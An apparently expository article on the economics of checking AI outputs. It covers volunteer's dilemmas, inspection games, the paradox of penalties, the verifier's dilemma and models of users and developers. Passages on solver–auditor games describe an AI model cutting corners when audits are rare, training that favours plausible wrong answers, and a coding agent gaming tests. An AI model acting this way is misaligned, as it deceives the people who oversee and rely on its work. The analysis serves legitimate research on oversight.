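In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan made a related argument about nuclear facilities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American plants, and Sagan warned that adding them could increase the risk. One reason is shirking, or free-riding. Another is *common-mode error*, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a new guard who is working for the attackers. A third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with these mechanisms and found support for shirking and common-mode error.

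How much shirking matters depends on how much each added person is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examines Sagan's example, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If guards succeed or fail independently, two are 84% effective together, five are 56% effective, and six are useless because each one's effectiveness has fallen to zero. Bunn instead has each added guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then reaches about 92% effectiveness with five guards and declines only slowly as more are added. With a 5% reduction, it comes close to 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

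Bunn finds the second version more plausible, because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, but says no public data show how strong the effect is. Larger groups can also do things that smaller ones can't, such as requiring two people for every critical task. The shape of the curve is just as uncertain for people who check AI outputs, so one can't tell from the theory whether a firm with three reviewers should add a fourth.

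Common-mode error makes a second check less useful and people less willing to do it. Suppose again that each check finds half of all errors, but that a fifth of errors look right to everyone, perhaps because the reviewers all lack the same expertise or use the same AI system to help them check. Each reviewer must then find 62.5% of the remaining errors. Two reviewers together miss 31% of all errors, compared with 25% if their checks were independent. The second check is now worth $4.69 to the person who does it, down from $6.25, so it no longer pays.

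### Checks in sequence

When an output passes from an analyst to a manager, the analyst can rely on the manager to check it later, and the manager can assume the analyst already has. Their choices depend on whether the manager can see what the analyst did.

Suppose a check always finds the error, and an error would cost the analyst and the manager $500 each. If the manager can see that the analyst hasn't checked, the manager will check. The analyst knows this and so doesn't check. This avoids the 4% of cases in which neither would check, but it leaves the check to the last person for whom checking is worthwhile. If the manager's check costs $15, because the manager has to find the accounts first, the pair spends $10 more than if the analyst had checked for $5.

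When the analyst and the manager choose how long to search, going in sequence can also make them miss more errors. Suppose each minute of searching has the same chance of success and the manager has only $250 at stake. Alone, the analyst would search for 16 minutes and miss 20% of errors, and the manager would search for nine minutes and miss 40%. If neither can see what the other does, the analyst does all the searching. If the analyst goes first and the manager can see how much work the analyst has done, the analyst does better by leaving the job to the manager. Searching for 16 minutes would cost the analyst about $13, made up of $8 in time and an expected loss of $5, while not searching costs only the expected loss of $10. The analyst therefore does nothing, and the share of missed errors doubles to 40%.

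Varian proves that in the total-effort case, a sequence like this never gives more reliability than simultaneous choices, and often gives less. The most reliable order is for the person with less to gain, relative to the burden of their effort, to go first. For weakest-link tasks, however, going in sequence helps because the first person can set a high standard, knowing that the second will match it, so the group reaches its best equilibrium.

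The manager often can't tell whether the analyst has checked, because a memo looks the same either way. The two are then back in the volunteer's dilemma, and 4% of the time neither checks. But this figure assumes that each knows how often the other checks. If each wrongly believes that the other checks 90% of the time, a check seems worth only $2.50, so neither ever checks and every error gets through. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two pilots who were supposed to independently confirm the identity of some helicopters. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The second law firm in the California case, which never asked where its research came from, may have made a similar assumption.

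This kind of mistaken trust is not an equilibrium, because either person would start checking if they knew how rarely the other checks. Telling them would therefore help, but not in the mixed equilibrium, where they already know.

### When each person uses AI for their own work

More often, people each use AI for their own work rather than sharing one output, and the errors they miss end up in work that others rely on. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) analyses this situation, starting from five strategies a user might adopt.

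| Strategy | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Reflective augmentation | Looks for objections to the output, and accepts a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for it |
| Collaborative synthesis | Sets the goals and refines the AI's suggestions over several rounds |
| Supervisory verification | Lets the AI produce a candidate, then audits it before using it |
| Selective offloading | Switches between the other strategies according to what an error would cost |
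| Instrumental delegation | Accepts outputs by default, unless an error is obvious |

Users move between strategies as their trust in the AI changes, as they notice errors, and as checking feels more or less burdensome. Hila expects them to settle into one of three patterns. People who mainly want to understand a subject delegate more as their trust grows, but less when they find errors (*adaptive recalibration*). People who want to produce as much as possible are slow to discover errors and keep delegating (*throughput lock-in*). Cautious people begin by checking everything and end up checking what matters most (*mixed assurance*).

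In modelling how users interact, Hila reduces each user's choice to responsible use, which includes verification where it is needed, or delegative use, which aims for the most output that will pass. Two users each get *R* if both are responsible and *P* if both delegate. If only one delegates, that user gets *T* and the responsible one gets *S*. Hila assumes that *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, which makes the game a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each user does better by delegating, no matter what the other does, but both would do better if both were responsible than if both delegated.

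Hila's paper is conceptual and has no data or simulation, so it doesn't measure these payoffs. The earlier example of a $5 check shows when the assumed order of payoffs would hold. At an error rate of 2%, a check saved the user $3.20 and other people $12.80. Suppose two colleagues each produce one such output, and all the harm to others falls on the other colleague. If both check, each pays $5, and if neither does, each loses $16. If only one checks, the one who delegates loses $3.20, and the one who checks loses $17.80, made up of $5 for the check and $12.80 from the other's errors. The colleagues therefore face a prisoner's dilemma at 2%, but at 5% both would check anyway, and at 0.5% both are right to delegate. The assumed order holds only at the error rates where under-checking occurs, and testing it in a workplace would take the same measurements.

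Hila adds a second game for small groups such as a start-up, in which members decide whether to disclose their use of AI and keep a record of where its claims come from. Everyone does best by matching the others and prefers a high standard to a low one. Such a group can settle on the high standard by talking, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma nobody has a reason to keep a promise to check. Hila argues that discussion creates commitments people feel bound by, and that it works better in small groups than in large ones.

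### The lock-in equation and three collective outcomes

To explain why people might go on delegating as results get worse, Hila adapts a model of technological lock-in by the economist Brian Arthur. The benefit that each user gets from delegating when *n* people do so is

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *P*(*n*) is now the quality of the results, *C* is the cost of the process and *r* is the gain from each additional person who works in the same way, for instance because their tools and habits fit together. Hila writes that quality falls as *n* rises, although the accompanying text says that it may rise at first and fall only after a threshold, once errors have spread and people have lost some of their ability to judge results.

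Each user's benefit from delegating grows with the number of users as long as *r* is larger than the quality lost per additional user divided by *C*. Suppose 100 people could delegate, quality is 10 − 0.05*n*, *C* is 1 and *r* is 0.08. As *n* goes from 0 to 100, quality falls from 10 to 5, but each user's benefit rises from 10 to 13. Whether anyone would stop delegating depends on the value of the alternative. Suppose careful use is worth 12, plus 0.08 for each careful user. If all 100 people are careful, each gets 20, and a person who switches to delegation gets about 10. If all 100 delegate, each gets 13, and a person who switches to careful use gets about 12. Both patterns are equilibria, so the group can get stuck delegating even though everyone would be better off if all were careful.

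This example is a coordination problem, since a person surrounded by careful users wants to be careful too. Hila describes lock-in as a prisoner's dilemma, but the equation also fits a coordination problem. A group with two equilibria needs only one push to reach careful use, which then sustains itself, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma people go back to delegating as soon as the pressure stops.

Hila describes three outcomes for a whole population. In *delegation lock-in*, careful users give in and delegate because they are at a disadvantage once most others have adopted the faster method. This is most likely when people don't discuss how they use AI and see only that others are producing more. In *stratified assurance*, a lasting minority of reflective and verifying users prevents complete lock-in, helped by local norms about acceptable use. In *high-integrity provenance*, institutions change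 the payoffs through disclosure rules, records of sources, audits and penalties. Hila considers all three plausible and none permanent, but gives no way to estimate their likelihood, so they are better read as scenarios than as predictions.

### Which dilemma fits which workplace

Delegating is the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma whatever others do, but in a volunteer's dilemma the best choice depends on what others do. A person who knew that nobody else would check would check the output themselves. Because of this difference, Archetti warns against treating every social dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma.

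The volunteer's dilemma fits people who share one output and would each lose enough from an error to check it themselves if no one else did, such as the co-authors of a brief or several engineers asked to review the same code change. They mainly lack a way to decide who checks, so naming one person can be enough if that person's check is reliable. The prisoner's dilemma fits people who each produce their own outputs and pass most of the damage from errors on to others, such as analysts who add AI summaries to a shared database. Naming a checker doesn't help the analysts much, because everyone already knows who should check each summary. Their employer has to make checking easier or make each analyst bear more of the damage from errors.

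One firm can have both problems. Each analyst may check too little because most of the harm from an error falls on others, and the three managers who read the analyst's summary may each leave the checking to the other two. A rota for the managers would fix only the second problem.

### When AI replaces effort on a team

*Collaborating with GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a different kind of shared work, in which team members choose how much effort to put into a project and divide the proceeds. The model covers effort in general, not checking specifically. One member's effort can make another's more worthwhile, as when software needs both a working interface and a working server. Free-riding can still occur, because each member bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit.

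In the paper's main example, two workers each receive 30% of the project's value and a manager keeps the rest. Without AI, the first worker makes full effort, the second makes a quarter of the maximum, and the project is worth 4. When AI is introduced, it can do slightly less than the second worker did, at no cost. The second worker then makes no effort, and the value falls to about 3.6. The first worker and the manager lose, but the second worker saves more in effort than the other two lose together, so the three are better off in total.

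Taitler and Ben-Porat also prove that an AI tool that adds almost nothing to a worker's contribution can reduce that worker's effort from the maximum to zero. This happens only if the worker was already nearly indifferent between maximum and zero effort, so the result shows what is possible rather than what is typical. Another of their results is that a manager can be better off keeping a worker who contributes almost nothing more than an AI replacement would, because removing that worker may lead the rest of the team to make less effort.

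## Why checking falls when errors are rare or heavily punished

In the volunteer's dilemma, the AI's error rate was the same whether or not anyone checked. But people who produce work for others may take less care when nobody checks it, and then the error rate depends on how much others check. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*, in which one side can cut corners and the other can spend effort to find out whether it did.

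In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) compares someone without an umbrella deciding whether to go out when it might rain with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed when the police might be nearby. The chance of rain is the same whether people go out or not, but the police have more reason to patrol when drivers speed. Tsebelis argues that it is a mistake to treat a responsive opponent's behavior as a fixed probability, like the chance of rain. He calls this mistake the *Robinson Crusoe fallacy*, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island until he found a footprint.

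The speeding game's only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that drivers speed some of the time and the police patrol some of the time. If the police always patrol, drivers stop speeding. The police then have no reason to patrol, so they stop, drivers speed again and the police come back.

### What keeps each side indifferent

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this game to AI systems that check one another. (This is not the group that studied radiologists.) A *solver*, such as a model that writes code, produces an answer. An *auditor* decides whether to send it for review, and in the basic version a review always shows whether the answer is good. The solver gets the same reward for a good answer as for any unaudited one. If an audit exposes a bad answer, the solver is punished with a lower payoff.

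Cutting corners also brings the solver a gain. For a person, this might be the time saved. For a language model, it might be the higher score that training can give to a plausible wrong answer than to an admission of uncertainty. The solver gets this gain for certain, but an audit then costs it the gap between reward and punishment. The two balance when

audit rate = gain from cutting corners / (reward − punishment).

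The auditor pays for every audit, earns a reward for each bad answer caught and may pay an extra charge for auditing a good one. Auditing breaks even when

rate of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm charge).

Both conditions must hold in the mixed equilibrium, so each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. The auditor checks at the rate that leaves the solver indifferent, and the solver gives good answers at the rate that leaves the auditor indifferent.

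Suppose the gain from cutting corners is 1 and the gap between reward and punishment is 4. The auditor then audits 25% of answers. If each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, each bad answer caught raises it by 10, and false alarms carry no extra penalty, 90% of answers are good. One audit in ten finds a bad answer, and that gain of 10 exactly offsets the loss from the ten audits.

Good behaviour without audits is an equilibrium only if cutting corners brings no gain. If audits are constant, it is an equilibrium only if the auditor loses nothing by auditing good answers, for instance because somebody else covers the whole cost.

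### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the punishment becomes harsher, so that the gap rises from 4 to 8. At first the auditor still audits 25% of answers. The solver now loses 2 on average by cutting corners and gains only 1, so it stops. The auditor then finds nothing, loses money on every audit and cuts back. Once audits fall below 12.5%, cutting corners becomes worthwhile again. In the new equilibrium, there are half as many audits as before and the same number of bad answers.

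| | Audit rate | Good answers | Bad answers that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 90% | 7.5% |
| Gap between reward and punishment doubled | 12.5% | 90% | 8.75% |
| Gain from cutting corners halved | 12.5% | 90% | 8.75% |
| Cost of an audit halved | 25% | 95% | 3.75% |
| Reward for a catch doubled | 25% | 95% | 3.75% |

The harsher punishment slightly raises the number of bad answers that get through, which hurts the people who rely on them. On average, the solver still does as well as if it had behaved, and the auditor still breaks even.

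Tsebelis proved this result for speeding fines, and Agarwal and colleagues credit him with it, calling it the *paradox of penalties*. He also found that paying people more for obeying the rules reduces enforcement and leaves the number of violations unchanged. Superiors in an organisation may still want large rewards and penalties, because these let them monitor less often. But to reduce misconduct, they have to change the monitor's payoffs. In the table, only a cheaper audit or a larger catch reward leads to more good answers.

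### How far the paradox holds

The paradox depends on the auditor being free to audit less. Suppose instead that a firm commits to auditing 26% of answers, whatever the audits find. With a gap of 4, a solver who cuts corners loses 1.04 on average to gain 1, so the solver never does it. With a gap of 8, auditing 13% is enough. Harsher punishment therefore reduces the audits needed without letting misconduct return, but the firm has to keep paying for audits that never find anything.

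It also takes time for auditors to start checking less, and harsher punishment works in the meantime. Tsebelis accepts this, but argues that the two sides can reach the mixed equilibrium without thinking strategically, by repeatedly switching to whatever has been working better for them. Agarwal and colleagues are less confident, and point to research in which this kind of learning cycles instead of settling down. An office might then alternate between crackdowns and neglect.

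In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), a published exchange about the result, Bianco objects that the game should be modeled as repeated, since the police and the public meet more than once. The exchange also debates whether two players are enough. Agarwal and colleagues note that the free-riding described in the previous section returns when there are several auditors.

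The evidence for the paradox is mixed. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because failing to confirm an effect doesn't show that there is none. Agarwal and colleagues report that harsher punishment does reduce inspection in laboratory inspection games, but that it also deters potential offenders more than the theory predicts.

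Honest mistakes can remove the paradox. Agarwal and colleagues extend the model to a solver that sometimes fails when it tries to behave, and to reviews that are sometimes wrong. Suppose 10% of the solver's answers are bad even when it tries to behave, and reviews reject 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. Reviews then reject 17% of its answers when it always behaves. An auditor who earns 10 per rejected answer and pays 1 per audit profits from auditing everything, and the solver always behaves because it expects to be audited. But more than half of the rejected answers, 9 out of 17, are good.

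### Training a solver and an auditor together

If the auditor's incentive fades as the solver improves, one response is to keep changing the rewards during training. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open language model, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote Python code for a programming problem or declined to answer. The auditor read the code and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined. In each of 80 rounds, a separate program chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked well on problems not used in training.

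The share of attempts in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. That share ended at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2% when the solver was trained without an auditor. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the solver with changing rewards submitted wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% under the simpler fixed rewards. When it answered, it was right more often than the other versions were.

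But it also declined much more often and solved fewer of the 400 problems than the version with the simpler fixed rewards. Declining is an easy way to avoid errors. When the researchers trained a solver alone with a small reward for declining, it submitted wrong code only 1% of the time, because it declined 97.5% of the time. They also ran each main method only once, so some of the difference could be luck. They didn't measure how raising the penalty alone affects auditing, so the experiment doesn't test the paradox.

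### The verifier's dilemma

An auditor can break even only if there are some bad answers to find. The *verifier's dilemma* is about what happens when there are none. The term comes from research on blockchains, public records of transactions that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, *miners* competed to add the next block of transactions. The winner earned a reward, but miners earned nothing for checking the transactions in each other's blocks. In 2015 Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena described how miners could therefore get ahead by skipping the checks that took a long time.

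Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016), in *How to verify computation with a rational network*, add that whether a miner gains from checking depends on what the others do. A miner who stops to check a block falls behind if the others build on it unchecked, but a miner who builds on it unchecked may waste the effort if the others reject it. Bitcoin faced the same danger in July 2015, when its record split for a time after some miners built on an invalid block without fully checking it. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, note that checking is essential to how Ethereum's network reaches agreement, although it went unrewarded.

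The miners' problem is partly one of free-riding, because they all benefit from a correct record whoever checks it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, give a version that arises even with a single verifier. They study a market in which a *prover* trains an AI model for payment, and a *verifier* repeats randomly chosen stages of the training to see whether the prover really did the work. Their argument has three steps:

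1. If verification works, no rational prover cheats.
2. If no prover cheats and checking costs something, the verifier does best to report success without checking.
3. If no verifier checks, cheating pays again.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment scheme has a pure equilibrium (one without random choices) in which the prover and all the verifiers are honest. Their proof assumes that verifiers report only success or failure, that honest checking always costs something, and that honest work always passes an honest check.

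To prove this, suppose everyone is honest. A verifier who checks will always report success. The verifier could send the same report without checking, receive the same payment and save the cost of checking, so honesty is not the best choice. Paying verifiers more doesn't help, because careful and lazy verifiers send the same report about the same honest work and so receive the same payment. A large fine for missing a cheat doesn't help either, as long as there are no cheats to miss.

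The theorem allows mixed equilibria, such as the one with 25% audits and 90% good answers. It also doesn't apply if honest work sometimes fails a check, as in the example with honest mistakes, or if verifiers must report something they can learn only by checking. Zhao and colleagues use this last exception by having provers plant harmless deviations for verifiers to find.

One might hope that a few real cheats would be enough to keep verifiers working. In the basic scheme that Zhao and colleagues analyse, however, a verifier does best not to check at all if

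chance of cheating < cost of checking one stage / extra payment for catching a cheat.

If checking a stage costs $1 and catching a cheat pays $50 more than passing honest work, verifiers stop checking when fewer than 2% of provers cheat. Raising the extra payment to $500 lowers the threshold to 0.2%, but no finite payment brings it to zero.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated the earnings of one verifier in a group of five, each supposed to check 50 stages. If all the provers were honest, the verifier earned the most by checking nothing, even when the other four checked all 50. If a substantial share of provers cheated, checking 20 to 30 stages was enough to catch them with high probability, so the verifier still had a reason to stop before 50.

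The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a similar argument about financial markets in 1980. If share prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would pay for research, and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough for the people who study them to recover their costs. The 10% of answers that are bad in the solver's game play the same role, because catching them makes the audits worthwhile.

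### When users check news for one another

Rarer errors can reduce checking even if nobody is trying to avoid punishment. *Misinformation in Social Media* (Cisternas and Vásquez 2022), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, models people deciding whether to check and share news on a platform. Sharing a true story brings a benefit, and sharing a false one brings a loss, which is larger for some users than for others. Users who would otherwise share a story unchecked check it only if the chance that it is false, multiplied by their loss from sharing a false story, exceeds the cost of checking. Rarer falsehoods therefore lead to less checking. If a check costs $1, these users check when they have more than $10 to lose if 10% of stories are false, but only when they have more than $50 to lose if 2% are.

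Users can also stop checking when falsehoods are very common, because too few checks turn up a true story worth sharing. If a check lowers a user's payoff by 3 and sharing a true story raises it by 5, checking is worthwhile only while fewer than 40% of stories are false. Above 40%, users who would lose a lot from sharing a falsehood share nothing, much as Kuhle's readers ignore the least reliable papers.

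So far each user could decide alone, but users also get news from one another, and those who check share only the true stories. Suppose a fifth of new stories are false, half the users check before sharing, and the rest share everything. In the model, 15.8% of the stories in circulation are false instead of 20%. When falsehoods are fairly rare, checks are strategic substitutes, meaning that the more others check, the safer it is to share without checking.

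At intermediate levels of false news, checks can become strategic complements. With the same cost of 3 and benefit of 5, and with 45% of new stories false, checking before sharing yields 0.55 × 5 − 3, or −0.25, if nobody else checks, so nobody starts. If 80% of users check and the rest share everything, only 33% of the stories in circulation are false, and checking yields about 0.35. Both outcomes are equilibria if 80% of users would lose more than about 9.1 by sharing a false story.

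There is also a mixed equilibrium between the two, in which exactly 40% of the stories in circulation are false and some users are indifferent between checking and sharing nothing. Reducing the cost of a check from 3 to 2.9 raises this break-even share to 42%. Much as in the paradox of penalties, the share of false stories has to leave users indifferent, so falsehoods become more common in this equilibrium. In the equilibrium with the most checking, however, a lower cost leads to more checking and fewer falsehoods.

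Cisternas and Vásquez prove that whenever users check in that equilibrium, they check less than would maximize users' average benefit per story, because each user ignores how a check benefits those who see the story later.

They also consider a filter that removes some false stories before anyone sees them. In the equilibrium with the most checking, a better filter leads users to check less, but a smaller share of the stories in circulation is false and users are better off. This holds even if producers of false news respond by making more of it. The fall in checking can't cancel the whole benefit, because users check less only when falsehoods are rarer.

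In the earlier example, reducing an AI's error rate from 4% to 3% made the group worse off, and there was no such correction because most of the loss fell on people who did no checking. Cisternas and Vásquez also measure welfare only by what users gain or lose from sharing, which leaves out the harm to someone who believes a false story, such as a patient who follows bad medical advice.

### A fixed AI tool does not choose to cheat

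The main objection to applying inspection games to people who use AI is that a finished AI tool, unlike a driver or a prover, can't respond to being checked. The objection is correct for a tool that doesn't change. In Tsebelis's comparison, such a tool is like rain, not like the police. If it invents 1% of its citations, it will do so whether or not users check them, as long as they keep asking for the same kind of thing. The last step of the verifier's dilemma then fails, because the tool's error rate doesn't rise when people stop checking. The paradox of penalties doesn't apply either, since nobody is weighing the punishment.

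Only the rule for one person then remains, under which people stop checking when errors become too rare to justify the effort. That outcome is stable, whether or not it is best for everyone. Users who have stopped checking may not notice when the situation changes, for instance when a new version replaces the tool or they start giving it harder tasks.

An AI system's training can respond to a lack of checking, even though the finished tool can't. This doesn't require the system to intend anything. When Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour incentivised, they mean only that the training signal makes it more likely. If the people who score a model's answers stop checking them, training favours answers that look right, and the next version may give more wrong answers that look right. A developer who sees that customers don't check has a similar reason to spend less on accuracy, as the next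 section discusses.

A colleague who uses the tool can also respond. Suppose an analyst writes memos with an AI tool that makes an error in 5% of them. The analyst can check a memo for $5, and a manager can review it for $15. Either check always finds an error if there is one. An error that neither catches costs the manager $500. The analyst cares only about the cost of checking and a $400 penalty for each error the manager finds.

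In equilibrium, the manager reviews 25% of memos and the analyst skips 60% of checks. Errors reach the manager in 3% of memos, just enough to justify a $15 review. The tool's error rate is fixed, but the analyst responds to incentives, so doubling the penalty to $800 halves the number of reviews, and the analyst still skips 60% of checks.

If the penalty stays at $400 and the tool's error rate falls to 4%, the analyst skips 75% of checks, and errors still reach the manager in 3% of memos. Once the error rate falls below 3%, a review isn't worth its cost even if the analyst never checks, so the manager stops reviewing. The analyst then has no penalty to fear and stops checking, and every error reaches clients. At an error rate of 2.9%, clients therefore receive errors in 2.9% of memos, up from 2.25% when the error rate was 5%.

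## When users' checking affects what developers build

An AI tool's developer, unlike the finished tool, can respond to how much users check, and has less reason to pay for safety if users never check. In *Trust as Monitoring*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model users who decide how much to check and developers who decide whether to make their products safe, with each side adapting to the other.

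They define *trust* in an AI system as checking it less often. By this definition, a person can use AI every day and hardly trust it. The definition needs some care, because people who have given up on a product also stop checking it.

The idea comes from *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020). In its model, two players meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma, and checking whether the other cooperated reduces a player's payoff. A trusting player checks every round until the other has built up a good record, and only occasionally after that. Checking too often is wasteful, but checking too rarely rewards players who cooperate until they are trusted and then defect. In a game of 50 rounds, such a player gets away with about four defections if the truster checks a quarter of the time, and about 21 if the truster checks one round in 25. An intermediate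 level of trust therefore does best when checking reduces the payoff. People seem to behave somewhat like this. In an experiment cited in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025), participants checked their partners less when checking cost money, and less in later rounds.

### Five kinds of user and two kinds of developer

In the newer model, a user and a developer meet at random and interact for ten rounds. The developer always makes a safe product or always makes an unsafe one, and the user follows one of five strategies. The payoffs below are averages per round, in arbitrary units. They use the parameter values from Bashir and colleagues' main runs, with 0.5 subtracted from the user's payoff for each check.

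| Strategy | What the user does | Payoff with a safe developer | Payoff with an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | Uses the AI every round and never checks | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Never use | Neither uses nor checks | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Uses the AI in the first round, checks every round, and uses it again only if the last round was safe | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Trusting | Plays tit-for-tat until three rounds in a row are safe, then always uses the AI and checks a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 |
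| Distrustful | Plays tit-for-tat until three rounds in a row are unsafe, then stops using the AI and checks a quarter of the time | 3.50 | −0.32 |

Trusting and distrustful users go back to tit-for-tat if a later check surprises them. With an unsafe developer, a tit-for-tat user loses 0.8 in the first round, or 0.08 per round on average, and loses another 0.5 per round by checking. The distrustful user does better here because the model assumes that users keep checking a product they no longer use.

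A developer earns 4 whenever someone uses its product. Safety costs 0.5 per round, and a developer pays a penalty of 0.1 each time someone uses an unsafe product. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 per round from anyone who uses AI. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of 0.39 per round from a user who does, because that user leaves after the first of the ten rounds.

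Successful strategies spread by imitation. Under *replicator dynamics*, the standard equations for modeling this, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

### Three outcomes that can last

Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that are stable, meaning that the population returns to them after a few people try something else.

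1. Nobody uses AI, and all developers are unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI harms its users. A user who tries it loses, and a developer who switches to safety pays for it without selling anything.
2. Everyone uses AI, and all developers are unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI still benefits its users, though less than safe AI would, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
3. Everyone uses AI, and all developers are safe. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

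Together, the conditions determine which of these outcomes can last.

| | Penalty below the cost of safety | Penalty above the cost of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe AI still benefits users | Everyone uses unsafe AI | Everyone uses safe AI |
| Unsafe AI harms users | Nobody uses AI | Either nobody uses AI or everyone uses safe AI |

In the bottom right cell, the outcome depends on where the population starts. If hardly anyone uses AI, even a large penalty on developers has no effect, because it applies only when someone uses an unsafe product.

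Nobody checks in any of the three outcomes, because once all developers behave alike, checking has a cost and doesn't benefit the user. The size of that cost doesn't affect whether the outcomes are stable, as long as it is above zero. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe, widely used AI requires both a sufficient penalty and affordable checking, but under their conditions, a sufficient penalty alone keeps that outcome stable. Checking affects whether the population reaches it and what happens on the way.

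### What happens as checking becomes more expensive

The main runs belong in the bottom left cell because unsafe AI harms its users and the penalty of 0.1 is well below the 0.5 cost of safety. The penalty therefore can't keep developers building safe AI, and any safety in these runs depends on users who check.

When the cost of checking is low, all developers quickly become safe. At a cost of 0.5, both populations go through cycles, and users who never check are usually the most common type. At a cost of 1, users stop using AI and developers no longer make it safe.

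The payoffs explain the difference. The best strategy for a user depends on how many developers are unsafe.

| Cost of a check | Using without checking is best | Some form of checking is best | Not using AI is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Under 7% unsafe | 7% to 97% | Over 97% |
| 0.5 | Under 51% unsafe | 51% to 92% | Over 92% |
| 1 | Under 80% unsafe | 80% to 84% | Over 84% |

When checking costs 0.1, users have reason to start as soon as a few developers turn unsafe. At 0.5, they have no reason to until half of developers are unsafe. Checking then spreads, unsafe developers lose customers, developers become safe again, and users stop checking. Imitation keeps carrying both sides past the balance point, whereas in the one-shot inspection game they could settle at steady rates of cheating and checking. At a cost of 1, checking is hardly ever the best choice, because by the time unsafe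 developers are common enough to justify it, users do almost as well by avoiding AI altogether.

### Free-riding on other users' checks

Suppose each of 100 users either never checks or follows the trusting strategy. Under the payoffs above, developers earn more from building safe products as long as at least 12 users check. Each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.5, which works out to about 0.24 per round for each of those 12 users, or less than 3 in total. The other 88 get equally safe products without checking.

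Each of the 12 users who check would gain 0.24 per round by stopping. But if one stops, unsafe products become slightly more profitable, and developers begin switching to them. Once all the developers have switched, each user who never checks gets −0.8 per round instead of 4. So a user who gains 0.24 by stopping can put 4.8 per round at risk for nearly everyone else. This resembles a volunteer's dilemma that needs 12 volunteers instead of one.

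In a large population, a single user's checks have no noticeable effect on developers. Users therefore check only for their own protection, which is worth little when developers are safe. More checking by others makes products safer, which makes checking less worthwhile. This makes checks strategic substitutes, even though no user needs to know what others do. Users in this model copy those who don't check because non-checkers get higher payoffs, not because they are numerous.

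*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of one person's discovery helping many others. In May 2024, Google introduced AI answers to search queries, and one of them recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. A post about it went viral, and after the bad publicity Google improved the feature, including for people who had never checked an answer. But the mistake was obvious, so noticing it took almost no effort.

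Free-riding is less of a problem when people check AI agents they run themselves. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a firm can use hidden tests to make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for code that only appears to work. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification, relative to what firms would choose privately, raises welfare even when adding verification without cutting capacity would not. Useful output barely changes because better control makes up for the lost capacity, and the agents waste less effort.

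### Chance and learning from experience

Replicator dynamics describe an infinitely large population in which better strategies always become more common. Bashir and colleagues also model 100 users and 100 developers who sometimes copy a worse strategy by chance. Adding the trusting and distrustful strategies to the other three increased AI use at every checking cost tested, and these two became dominant when that cost was below about 0.2. When the penalty was high, most users adopted AI without checking, consistent with the stability conditions.

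In a third version, simulated users and developers learn from their own results instead of copying others. They use *Q-learning*, in which each one keeps a running estimate of how well each strategy has worked and usually picks the best, but occasionally tries one at random. When checks were free, developers became safe. At a cost of 1, more users stopped checking, but enough trusting users remained to deter most developers from becoming unsafe. At a cost of 2, checking stopped, developers became unsafe and users left.

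In all three methods, a low checking cost supports safe products and a very high one destroys both safety and use, at least when penalties are low. The methods differ in how high the cost must be to cause this collapse. With imitation in an infinite population, it happened at a cost of 1, while the learners still had mostly safe products at that cost. The learners' result also depends on how they learn. When they tried random strategies 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2, but safety collapsed at a cost of 1 when they learned faster and experimented less.

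Experimenting helps because it keeps some users checking after checking no longer benefits them. When users experiment 10% of the time, random choice alone puts 6% of them on one of the three checking strategies, about half the share needed to keep developers building safe systems. Real users might also keep checking out of habit or professional duty, which would have a similar effect.

### When a check can be wrong

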